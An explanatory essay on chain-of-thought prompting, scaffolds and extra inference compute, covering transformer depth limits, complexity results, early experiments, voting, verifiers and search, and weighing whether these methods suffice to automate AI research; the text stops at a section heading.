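# Chain-of-thought prompting and scaffolding: what they add to AI models, and whether they are enough to automate research

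## The methods, the goal and the claim that connects them

Chain-of-thought prompting and scaffolding are two ways to get better work from an AI language model without retraining it. Chain-of-thought prompting uses instructions or examples to get the model to write intermediate steps before its answer. A scaffold, which some developers call a harness, is a program that runs the model repeatedly and gives it tools, memory and checks on its work. Both methods came into wide use between 2022 and 2024, and most AI systems that now write software or help with research depend on some version of them. Their success has led some people to claim that these methods, with enough computing power, are sufficient for AI to do AI research on its own.

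### What a language model computes

Kojima, Gu and colleagues define a language model, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), as a model that estimates the probability distribution over text. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these:

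$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

To produce text, a program picks one token from the distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. Picking tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, is called sampling, and it is why the same question can get different answers.

Each run of the network, called a forward pass, does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic, whether the next token is "the" or the last digit of a hard sum. A model that must answer in the next token therefore has one pass to find the answer. If it writes 500 tokens first, it gets 500 more passes, each with everything written so far as input.

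Training sets the numbers inside the network, called its weights. In the main phase, an algorithm goes through a huge body of text and adjusts the weights to make each actual next token more probable. Developers usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the kinds of output that score well become more likely. After that, the weights normally stay fixed. Here, "underlying model" means the trained network with its weights fixed, apart from any prompt or program around it.

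Training compute is the computation used to set a model's weights, and inference compute is the computation used to run the model. Training GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, took about 3 × 10²³ operations, according to an Epoch AI estimate reproduced in *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per weight, so a thousand-token answer from GPT-3 takes about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ operations, about a billionth of the training compute. That leaves a lot of room to use more compute on a single hard question, although the model is trained only once and every question requires more inference compute.

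### One example of each method

The standard illustration of chain-of-thought prompting comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The researchers asked a model how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the prompt began with a sample question about tennis balls and only its final answer, the model answered 27. When the sample answer also showed the working, the same model, with unchanged weights, wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

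In 2022, Kojima and colleagues showed that the technique works even without a sample question. Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" raised one model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 10.4% to 40.7%. Wei and colleagues, also in 2022, saw gains only in models of around 100 billion weights. Smaller models wrote fluent nonsense and did worse than they had without the technique. Many current models write out their reasoning without being asked, because reinforcement learning has trained them to. This trained reasoning can look just like prompted reasoning, but it comes from a change to the model's weights.

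As an example of scaffolding, suppose the task is to fix a software bug. On its own, a model can only output a guess at the repair. A scaffold sends the model the bug report and a list of commands it may use. The model outputs a command to open a file, and the scaffold opens it, adds its contents to the model's input and runs the model again. The model then outputs an edit, followed by a command to run the tests. One test fails, so the scaffold adds the error message to the input, and the loop continues until the tests pass or the budget runs out. The model only produces text, and the scaffold, which is ordinary software, opens the files, runs the tests and keeps the record.

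The two methods are less distinct than you would expect from their names. Kojima and colleagues called their model twice per question, first to get the reasoning and then, with that reasoning added to the prompt, to get a final answer in a usable format. Those two calls already make a very small scaffold. The distinction that matters for whether the methods are enough to automate research is between changing what surrounds a model's weights and changing the weights themselves.

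### Three levels of automated research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research and development into four stages: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments (including writing code and gathering data), running the experiments, and analysing the results. These stages can be automated to very different degrees, and people who argue about "automated research" often have different degrees in mind, so it helps to define three.

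The lowest is the research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that does well-specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher a few days. In September 2026 the company announced that, by its own measurements, it had such a system. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a quick, reliable way to check success. Someone else decides that the task is worth doing, and at OpenAI people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

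A system at the next level up carries a whole project from idea to result. It chooses a question, designs and runs an experiment to answer it, notices when a bug has produced the result, and interprets the findings. People may still choose between finished projects and decide how much computing power each project gets. The "automated AI researcher" that OpenAI wants to have by March 2028 seems to belong at about this level, since the company describes it as working under human supervision.

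At the highest level of automation, research would go on just as fast and just as well without human researchers. Forethought, a research organisation, uses the abbreviation ASARA for AI systems that automate AI research and development. It argues that soon after these systems exist, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are human researchers today.

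The gap between the top level and anything below it is larger than it sounds. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, another chapter of his 2024 series, Aschenbrenner points out that when machines do 70% of a job, the other 30% soon limits the overall speed. If AI did 70% of the work instantly and people then did the rest at their old speed, the whole job would go about 3.3 times as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast. The human limit disappears only at 100%. Aschenbrenner also allows that the last tenth of a researcher's job may be especially hard to automate, though he expected this to add only a couple of years.

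Much of the evidence about progress towards these levels uses a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that the model has an even chance of completing, where length is the time a human expert needs. The time horizon measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long the model can work unattended.

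### The claim in four premises

The sufficiency claim rests on four premises, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others, so readers can accept some parts of the claim and reject the rest.

1. Written reasoning and scaffolds add much to a fixed model.
2. The gain keeps growing as compute grows.
3. What they add includes what research needs, and not only skill at well-specified tasks.
4. Nothing else, such as compute for experiments, holds research back.

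The apples example and the GSM8K scores support premise 1, at least for school mathematics in 2022, but they provide very little support for premise 2. A method can quadruple a score and then stop helping. Even if it keeps helping, further gains may become unaffordable. If every tenfold increase in compute adds the same few points, the sixth increase brings the compute required to a million times the original amount.

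Premise 3 is about the kind of gain rather than its size, and the way researchers measure progress makes it hard to assess. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with success criteria that a computer can score. METR acknowledges that most jobs involve other people and goals that no algorithm can score, and that its agents did worse on messier tasks. Its human testers also came to each task with little background, so an eight-hour task is closer to a day's work for a new hire than for someone who knows the project. METR (2026) adds that people can't necessarily delegate every task shorter than a model's time horizon, because some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Research also requires what researchers call taste, which is skill in choosing the questions, experiments and results worth pursuing. METR's tasks were not designed to measure taste, so a model could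 have a very long time horizon on them and poor taste, or the other way round.

Premise 4 concerns the laboratory rather than the model. AI research depends on experiments, which need expensive chips. A million automated researchers with the same chips as before might spend most of their time waiting to use them. Aschenbrenner calls this probably the most important bottleneck, but argues that automated researchers would avoid bugs, choose better experiments and learn more from small ones, and so would get at least ten times as much out of the same hardware. The tenfold figure is his judgement, backed by conversations with people at AI laboratories rather than by measurement.

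Which premises must hold, and how fully, depends on the level of automation. An AI intern requires only premise 1 and, to a fair degree, premise 2. A system that runs its own projects also requires premise 3. Full automation requires premise 3 to hold without exception, because the claim fails if any part of the job still goes better with a human involved. Premise 4 matters mostly for the effects of automation, since a laboratory could automate every researcher and progress might still barely speed up.

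### A narrow and a broad reading

"These methods" is ambiguous, and a good deal of disagreement comes from that. On the narrow reading, the claim is that an existing model, with its weights unchanged, will do research if it has the right prompts and scaffolding. The broad reading also includes training models to reason and act, and retraining them at greater scale. The claim is then that the present approach as a whole will automate research.

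Premise 2 can fail on the narrow reading and still hold on the broad one. Aschenbrenner observed in 2024 that GPT-4 could use only some hundreds of tokens of reasoning coherently, and that it went off course or got stuck when it ran for much longer. For a single line of reasoning on that fixed model, the premise therefore failed on the narrow reading, because extra inference compute soon stopped improving the answer. Aschenbrenner proposed using a small amount of reinforcement learning to teach the model to catch its own errors, make plans and search among possible solutions. If the retrained model can produce a better answer with ten thousand tokens than with a thousand, the premise holds on the broad reading.

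The narrow reading is the stronger claim and the easier one to test, because researchers can hold the weights fixed, vary the program and measure the effect. The broad reading is more likely to be true but harder to test, since a new model usually comes with new training, a new scaffold and a bigger inference budget all at once. In its broadest form, it amounts to little more than the claim that AI will keep improving.

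### Who put the idea forward

An early version of the claim, close to the narrow reading, appeared in July 2023 in "Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities", a post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He was discussing whether publishing evaluations of AI agents does more good than harm. He did not claim that scaffolds would automate research, but his case rested on the view that systems made of chain of thought and task decomposition, with steps that people can follow, were the most plausible route from models weaker than humans to trustworthy systems stronger than humans. He also worried about an "overhang": if companies put billions into larger models and only millions into agents, a little extra work on agents might suddenly make AI systems much more capable.

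In the comments on the post, he offered to bet that the gaps would widen between a model's immediate answers, its answers after written reasoning and its answers with tools. He conceded that more elaborate agents added little at the time, and guessed that training agents end to end, on the final outcome of whole tasks, would make at most a marginal difference. A critic in the same thread disagreed and expected companies to train the behaviour in with reinforcement learning. The critic was right about what developers would do. METR notes that they now train models extensively on tasks that a computer can grade.

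Aschenbrenner's version, a year later, was broad from the start. His series *Situational Awareness* splits progress into more computing power, more efficient algorithms and "unhobbling", his word for removing obvious handicaps that keep a model from using abilities it already has. His list of unhobblings includes chain of thought, scaffolds and tools, but also reinforcement learning from human feedback and other training after the main phase. One of his examples combines gains from training and scaffolding. On a set of METR's agent tasks, GPT-4's base model scored 5%, the publicly released version 20%, and a later version nearly 40%. The first gain came from extra training, and the second from still more training together with better tools and scaffolds. He does not say how much each contributed to the second gain.

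Aschenbrenner's boldest argument concerned inference compute. Assuming that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, he estimated that a few hundred tokens correspond to a few minutes of work and a few million to several months. He then used a result from the board game Hex, where about 16 times more computation during play could replace ten times more training. If language models followed a similar rule, he wrote, ten thousand times more inference compute might be equivalent to roughly a thousand times more training, which he compared to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Hex has fixed rules and a clear winner, so applying the result to research assumes much of premise 3. He thought that all the improvements together would probably require a somewhat better base model than GPT-4, "possibly not even that much better", and he called it strikingly plausible that models could do an AI researcher's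 job by 2027.

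## Why writing out the steps helps a model, and on which tasks

Aschenbrenner's estimate of the possible gains from inference compute assumes that a model can turn extra tokens into better answers. For some kinds of problem, there is a good explanation of how it does so, starting with the structure of the network.

### Layers, tokens and swapped cups

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer holds a list of numbers for every token in its input and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a further calculation updates each list. All the tokens can go through a layer at the same time, but the layers must run one after another, because each needs the output of the one below. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so in a single pass it can do at most 96 layers' worth of steps that depend on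 one another.

Writing a token gets around that limit. The token comes out at the top of the stack of layers and goes back in at the bottom, so the next pass can start from a result that took the previous pass all of its layers to reach. Five hundred tokens allow a chain of up to 48,000 layers. Each token is a choice from a vocabulary of about 50,000, so it carries very little information, but enough for a digit or a name.

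A small example shows the difference. Five cups, A to E, stand in a row. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then those in positions 2 and 5, then 3 and 4, then 1 and 2. Which cup is now in position 4? A model that writes the order after each swap produces this:

$$ABCDE \to CBADE \to CEADB \to CEDAB \to ECDAB$$

The answer is A. Each arrow is an easy step that copies the previous row and swaps two letters. With a hundred swaps, the model would write a hundred rows, and the last would be no harder to write than the first.

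A model that answers at once has to work out, within its layers, the combined effect of all the swaps. Their order matters, since swapping positions 1 and 3 and then 3 and 4 gives a different row from making the same two swaps in the opposite order. Coin flips are easier because only the number of flips matters. The model could merge neighbouring swaps into pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on, which takes only seven rounds for a hundred swaps, but it would have to have learned to do this.

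Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers from scratch on a version of the cups problem. The models had to combine a series of rearrangements of five objects. Without written steps they were right about 20% of the time, the same as guessing among five, and with written steps they solved the task. The researchers also trained some models to predict the intermediate orders but didn't let them feed those predictions back in. These models still did badly, even though they received the same information about the task during training. On running sums, where the order of the terms doesn't matter, shallow models without this feedback did reasonably well on shorter sequences.

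*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) compares the tokens a model writes to the variables in a program. It reports that having the intermediate results there to read matters more than the form they are written in. A model can use compressed versions of them, but its reasoning fails if they are compressed too much.

The extra steps don't have to be text. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), a transformer that loops through its layers several times before producing a token can do any deterministic computation that written steps allow, in as many loops as there would be steps, but people could not read what happens in those loops. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* measures such hidden computation by the longest chain of computation in a system that does not pass through something readable,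 such as a written token. It takes this measure from a 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues. In an ordinary transformer, the number of layers limits the length of this chain.

### What the theorems establish

Computer scientists have turned the cups argument into proofs. They start from a class of problems called TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve it for inputs of any length, using AND, OR, NOT and majority-vote gates whose number grows no faster than some power of the input length. A single pass of a transformer is much like such a circuit, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, finds that essentially all known results for transformers without written steps place them inside TC⁰.

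Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how this changes with the number of steps. Let *n* be the length of the input and *t*(*n*) the number of tokens that the model may write before it answers. CoT(*t*(*n*)) stands for all the problems that some transformer can solve within that allowance. Their main result is:

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n)+\log n)$$

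The left-hand side covers the problems that a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, can solve in about *t*(*n*) steps, and the right-hand side covers those it can solve with about that much memory. To prove the left-hand part, Merrill and Sabharwal constructed a transformer by hand. Each token it writes simulates one step of the machine by recording the machine's new state, the symbols it wrote and the direction it moved. To look up what is stored at a given place on the machine's tape, the transformer uses attention to find the most recent token that recorded a change there.

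The number of steps matters a great deal, as these results of theirs show:

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Only problems that need very little memory (the class L) |
| About *n* | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including the cups |
| Any power of *n* | Exactly the class P: everything that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is some power of *n* |

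Li and colleagues explain that a handful of tokens adds little because there are so few possible short chains that a shallow circuit could try them all in parallel and keep the one that fits. They also prove a result closely related to the main one, that a transformer can imitate any circuit with *T* gates by writing *T* tokens, one per gate. Earlier, Feng and colleagues had studied arithmetic expressions and systems of equations. According to the summary of their work in *Whirlwind Tour of Chain of Thought Literature Relevant to Automating Alignment Research* (sevdeawesome, 2024), a transformer of limited depth can't answer such problems directly unless its size grows faster than any power of the input length, but one of constant size can solve them if it writes out the derivation in ordinary mathematical notation.

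These results depend on assumptions. The claim that written steps help on the cups problem assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than the next class up, NC¹. Most experts believe this, but nobody has proved it. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses a slightly generalised normalisation step and an idealised form of attention, which spreads its weight equally over the tokens it selects and ignores the rest. Li and colleagues allow a different network for each input length, whereas a real model uses the same weights for all lengths.

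The limits also describe what happens as inputs grow without bound. Thirty rounds of pairwise merging can combine a billion swaps, so the theorems don't rule out a 96-layer model handling any list of swaps a person is likely to give it. If such a model fails on ten swaps, the cause is what it has learned.

The positive results have a similar gap. They prove that suitable weights exist, but Merrill and Sabharwal point out that this does not mean training will find them. Their upper bounds do apply to trained models, since a model can't learn to do what no setting of its weights could do. Applying the construction to a universal Turing machine would give a single fixed transformer that runs any program in its prompt, given enough tokens. This would literally satisfy the narrow reading, but it wouldn't help, because somebody would still have to write the program that does research.

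Sevdeawesome describes a 2023 proof by Eran Malach that even a simple next-token predictor can learn any computation a computer can carry out, if its training data includes the intermediate steps. The same post covers *Why think step by step?*, which offers an explanation based on statistics instead of depth. Two facts may rarely appear together in the training text, which leaves the model without a good estimate of how they are related. If each often appears with a third fact, writing down that third fact lets the model use two connections it knows well. By this explanation, written steps could help even on a problem with only two steps.

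### The founding experiments

Before most of the theory was developed, Wei and colleagues compared prompts that showed the working for sample problems with prompts that gave only the answers. They used the same eight sample problems for four of their five mathematics benchmarks. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, showing the working raised the score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, from 17.9% to 56.9%, and that of GPT-3 from 15.6% to 46.9%. PaLM scored 94.1% with or without the working on problems that needed only one operation, but its score rose from 42.2% to 94.7% on a set of problems that needed several. The gain was larger for problems with more steps, as the cups argument would lead us to expect.

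Wei and colleagues then tested which part of the method improved results. They ran LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion weights, on GSM8K and on MAWPS, an easier set of problems, many of which take only a step or two.

| What the sample answers contained | GSM8K | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 6.5% | 43.2% |
| An equation, then the answer | 5.4% | 50.1% |
| A row of dots, then the answer | 6.4% | 41.3% |
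| The answer, then the reasoning | 6.1% | 43.6% |
| The reasoning, then the answer | 14.3% | 57.9% |

The dots gave the model extra passes through the network but no way to write down intermediate results, and they did not help. Li and colleagues say their theory explains this, because a dot carries no result back to the bottom layer. Putting the reasoning after the answer tested whether the worked examples help only by letting the model retrieve relevant knowledge. If so, the reasoning should help equally in either position, but it helped only when it came before the answer.

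The equations helped on the easy problems but not on GSM8K, where the hard part is turning the story into an equation. In one problem, a table tennis player scores 4 points in the first twenty minutes and 25% more in the next twenty. Asked for an equation, LaMDA wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) and answered 6. When it worked in sentences, it found that the second score was 5 and the total 9. But these results come from a weak model that got six in seven GSM8K problems wrong even with the best prompt, and the finding about dots has since needed correcting.

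Another test bears on whether a model is copying a pattern or following a procedure. PaLM had to join the last letters of the words in a name. It was nearly always right on two-word names, the length used in all the worked examples. It scored 94.8% on three-word names and 63.0% on four-word names, compared with close to zero on both without written steps. What PaLM learned from the examples therefore carried over to longer names, but its accuracy fell quickly as words were added.

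Kojima and colleagues, who replaced the worked examples with a single sentence, add a comparison close to the cups. On a task that involved tracking three shuffled objects, the model scored 31.3% when it answered directly, about what guessing would give, and 52.4% when it had the instruction to think step by step. They also tried other wordings on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems on which the model scored 17.7% with no such sentence:

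- "Let's think step by step": 78.7%
- "Let's think": 57.5%
- "Don't think. Just feel.": 18.8%
- "Abrakadabra!": 15.5%

A sentence in the prompt helps if it leads the model to write out its reasoning, but an arbitrary phrase doesn't. Eight worked examples did even better, at 93.0%.

Some of the gains that Kojima and colleagues list are smaller than they look. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the model's score without step-by-step reasoning was 12.7% with one way of asking for the final answer and 54.3% with another. The lower score mostly reflects the model's failure to answer yes or no. Step-by-step prompting did not improve on the higher score. GSM8K does not have this problem, as the corresponding scores were 10.4% and 12.5%.

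### Where the prompt helps

To find out which tasks benefit from chain-of-thought prompting, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 papers from three conferences. They found 110 that compared it with direct answers, with 1,218 comparisons in total. The average gain was 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or finding a path through a graph), 12.3 points on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.1% with direct answers and 56.8% with chain-of-thought prompting.

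They then ran their own tests, with 14 models and 20 datasets, and saw the same pattern. The gain reached 66.9 points on GSM8K for one model. On questions of common sense, reading comprehension and language understanding, it was close to zero. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where either the question or the model's output contained an equals sign.

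Sprague and colleagues also separated planning a solution, such as turning a word problem into equations, from carrying it out. Written steps helped mainly with carrying it out, but a program that solves equations or logical formulas does that better. Models that wrote a plan and passed it to such a solver beat models that did both parts in words. Wei and colleagues had earlier found a similar benefit from letting a calculator redo the arithmetic in LaMDA's written steps, which raised its MAWPS score from 57.9% to 69.3%. Chain-of-thought prompting therefore helps most on work that a scaffold with the right tool can take over.

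These results are some evidence against the sufficiency claim on its narrow reading, because Premise 3 requires the methods to improve judgement as well as calculation, and nearly all the gains here are in calculation. But the tasks that showed no gain were mostly short multiple-choice questions that a person could also answer without reasoning on paper, such as where on a river one could fill a cup while holding it upright. Choosing between two research projects takes longer and more deliberate thought, and none of the 20 datasets tests anything like it.

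Telling a model to think step by step also helps much less than it used to. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School, 2025) tested a range of models on graduate-level science questions, asking each question 25 times. Models without trained reasoning did somewhat better on average with the instruction, but their answers varied more and they sometimes missed questions they otherwise got right. For models that already reason, the instruction changed scores by about three points, up or down depending on the model, and answers took 20% to 80% longer. Written reasoning still matters to these models, but they are now trained to produce it without being told.

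### What models can do without writing

Researchers can test how much written steps help a model by forbidding them. One task in *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) gives the values of some variables with nonsense names, defines others in terms of them, and tells the model to answer immediately with just a number. In one example, the model must start from 50 and calculate 100, then 79, 158 and finally 129, while ignoring irrelevant variables.

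Models can do only a few steps without writing them out. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measured how many simple steps a model can chain together in one reply. Each step looks up a value and combines it with a running result. Even very large models, including DeepSeek-V3 with 670 billion weights and Kimi K2 with about a trillion, failed beyond six steps when they had to answer directly. They could do significantly more when they wrote out the steps.

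Six steps is far fewer than the number of layers would allow, which again suggests that the limit comes from what the models have learned, and that limit can change. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, solves 45% of a set of fairly easy competition mathematics problems with no written reasoning, and about 91% with up to 12,000 tokens of it. If the prompt repeats the problem five times, Opus solves about half of the problems that would take a typical entrant in the American AIME qualifying competition three or four minutes. These times are rough because Opus estimated them itself. This is still far more than the models of 2022 could do without written reasoning, but any research task requires much more than a few minutes of school mathematics.

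Recent models get some benefit from filler, unlike LaMDA, which did not benefit from dots. Opus 4.5's score rises from 45% to 51% when the prompt includes the numbers from 1 to 300 before the answer, and the gain is the same if the prompt describes the numbers as a distraction. This is consistent with the explanation based on layers, because each extra token lets the network do more work in parallel but doesn't add sequential steps. The six-point gain is small compared with the 46 points gained by letting the model write out its steps.

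### Does the reasoning break on unfamiliar problems?

Some researchers have argued that written reasoning is largely imitation, which looks like a procedure on familiar problems but fails on unfamiliar ones. The best-known argument for this is *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025), which tested reasoning models on puzzles whose difficulty can be increased gradually. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

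On easy puzzles, the reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones. They did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but beyond some level of difficulty both kinds scored zero. Close to that level, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the correct algorithm in the prompt did not prevent the drop to zero. The number of moves a puzzle required did not fully explain the failures. One model could solve a Tower of Hanoi that took 31 moves but failed on a river-crossing puzzle that took 11. The researchers suspected that it had seen few river crossings of that size in training.

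Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs of people cannot all cross under the rules in a boat that holds three. Models still scored zero on them. Lawsen also objected that the longest Tower of Hanoi solutions exceeded the models' output limit. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, which at about ten tokens a move is roughly 330,000 tokens, several times the limit. When he asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, models produced a correct one.

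The point about unsolvable puzzles is right. Output limits explain only some of the other failures, since a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, which would have fitted easily. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran both puzzles and let the models work through the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time. The models still had trouble at around eight disks. They could solve river crossings with more than a hundred pairs when a solution existed, but those puzzles are easier than their size suggests. They need a boat that holds at least four people, so two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and this can be repeated until everyone is over.

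Compounding errors partly explain a sudden collapse. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes *N* moves without error with probability *p*ᴺ. At 99% accuracy per move, it has a 28% chance of finishing seven disks (127 moves) and about one chance in 30,000 of finishing ten. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% increases the length it can complete half the time from about 69 moves to 693. Real errors are not independent, however. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* describes "self-conditioning", in which a model becomes more likely to err once its input contains its own earlier mistakes. Telling the model to check its work did not fully fix this.

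Only one part of Apple's argument still holds: the models of 2025 could not be trusted to carry out a long procedure by writing out each step, even when they were given the procedure. This is a limited handicap for research, because a scientist who needed 32,767 moves would also write a program, and a model in a scaffold can run the program it writes.

Unfamiliar problems matter more, because research consists of them. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues trained small models from scratch on puzzles that transform strings of letters, so the researchers knew exactly what was in the training data. When the test puzzles combined the transformations in new ways, or were longer than those in training, the models wrote fluent steps that led to wrong answers. A little extra training on the new kind of puzzle restored their performance.

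Very small models trained on one type of puzzle are poor stand-ins for models trained on much of the internet, which will have seen something related to most problems. PaLM's results with longer names suggest that large models can apply a procedure to inputs somewhat longer than those in their examples. But Zhao and colleagues remedied the weakness in their models by changing the weights. If large models have even a milder form of this weakness, prompts alone will not help them much with new kinds of problems, and developers will have to keep training them on each new kind.

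## What more computation at answer time buys

One way to use more inference compute on a question is to have the model reason for longer. A program can also run the model many times and choose among the answers, or search by judging partial solutions along the way and continuing only the promising ones. All of these methods work on a model with fixed weights, so they directly test premise 2, that the gain keeps growing as compute grows.

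### A longer chain

*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1-32B, an open model trained to reason, on AIME competition problems with different token budgets. Accuracy was 37.8% at 2,000 tokens, 46.5% at 4,000 and 53.8% at 8,000. The second doubling raised accuracy slightly less than the first, though it used twice as many additional tokens. Research in this area often finds a roughly constant gain each time compute doubles.

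Extra reasoning can also stop helping. Many current models have a setting for how long they reason, and *GIM* (2026), a test that combines several kinds of thinking, measured what each level adds. Moving Claude Opus 4.6 from low to high improved its performance by about as much as the gap between two leading models. Moving GPT-5.4 Pro from high to its top setting made almost no difference. Across models, moving from medium to high improved logic about twice as much as knowledge of the world, which fits the earlier finding that written steps mostly help with calculation.

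### Many attempts and a vote

The simplest way to use many attempts is to let them vote. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced this method, which is also called majority voting:

1. The program gives the model a chain-of-thought prompt.
2. It samples many complete answers, so that the reasoning varies from one to the next.
3. It ignores the reasoning and returns the final answer that came up most often.

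If $y_i$ is the final answer of attempt *i*, and the bracket counts 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise, the output is

$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_y \sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[y_i=y]$$

PaLM's score on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4% with 40 attempts per question, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), and returns diminish beyond about 40 attempts.

Voting can work even if the model is usually wrong. If 30% of its attempts reach the right answer and the others scatter over dozens of wrong ones, the right answer wins. But if 35% of attempts give the same wrong answer, a vote among a thousand attempts has less than a 3% chance of being right, while a single attempt still has a 30% chance. This is because extra votes make the most common answer more certain to win, even when it is wrong. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) concludes that, without a way to check answers, extra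 attempts soon stop helping and can lower accuracy. Voting also requires answers that can match exactly, which is common for sums but very rare for research proposals.

### Coverage and the checker

A verifier may be a set of software tests or a second model trained to score answers. The program generates *k* attempts, runs the verifier on each separately, and returns one that passes or the one with the highest score. It can therefore return a right answer that appears once instead of a wrong one that appears fifty times.

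This can work only if there is a right answer to find. Coverage, or pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

$$\text{coverage}=1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model answers correctly on 2% of attempts (*p* = 2%) and makes 100 attempts (*k* = 100), the chance that they all fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. Coverage, the chance that at least one attempt is correct, is therefore about 87%.

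Now suppose the checker accepts every right answer but also 2% of wrong ones. On average the hundred attempts include 2 right answers, which it accepts, and 98 wrong ones, of which it accepts about 2. Only about half of the accepted answers are right. More generally, if the checker accepts a fraction *f* of wrong answers, then

$$\text{share of accepted answers that are right}=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

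The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. From a thousand attempts, the checker would accept about 20 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so a system that returned the first accepted answer would still be wrong half the time. A checker that accepted only 0.02% of wrong answers would raise the share of accepted answers that are right to 99%. On a harder problem, where one attempt in a thousand succeeds, fewer than 5% of the answers the original checker accepted would be right. The benefit of repeated attempts therefore depends on how well the checker rejects wrong answers, and problems that need more attempts also need a stricter checker.

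Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this effect in real code. They had models solve short programming problems, checked the solutions with a benchmark's standard tests, and then ran much more thorough tests on those that passed. Solutions from weaker models failed the thorough tests more often. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by the stronger GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When the researchers added a penalty for each wrong solution that passed the standard tests, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computation was free. This is because problems that take many attempts are harder, and a passing solution to a harder problem is more likely to be wrong.

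### Search

Search applies the check before an answer is complete. *Tree of Thoughts* (2023) treats a problem as a tree whose branches are possible next steps. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) illustrates the method with the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers to make 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, a search could go like this:

1. The model proposes several first moves. One is 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 6, 9 and 13.
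2. The model judges, for each move, whether the remaining numbers can still make 24.
3. The program keeps the promising moves and asks the model to continue from them. One continuation is 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4 and 6.
4. The program repeats this until a branch reaches 24, here with 4 × 6. If a branch comes to a dead end, it can return to an earlier one.

If a single chain of reasoning starts with a bad step, the model may waste all its remaining tokens following it. A search can drop that step at once, but it calls the model many more times and depends on judging unfinished solutions well.

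Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested how far such judgements can be trusted in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*. They used competition mathematics problems and a network trained to estimate, after each step, how likely a solution is to end up correct. In beam search, their program sampled several first steps, kept those the network scored highest, sampled continuations of those, and repeated. In lookahead search, it also ran each candidate a few steps further before scoring it.

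Beam search beat simply choosing among finished answers at small computation budgets, but often did worse at large ones. Lookahead search, the most thorough method, generally did worst for the amount of computation it used. Some of the solutions it found ended in repetitive filler, and others were only a step or two long. As a program searches harder for a high score, it more often finds solutions that score well but are wrong.

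### The measurements of 2024

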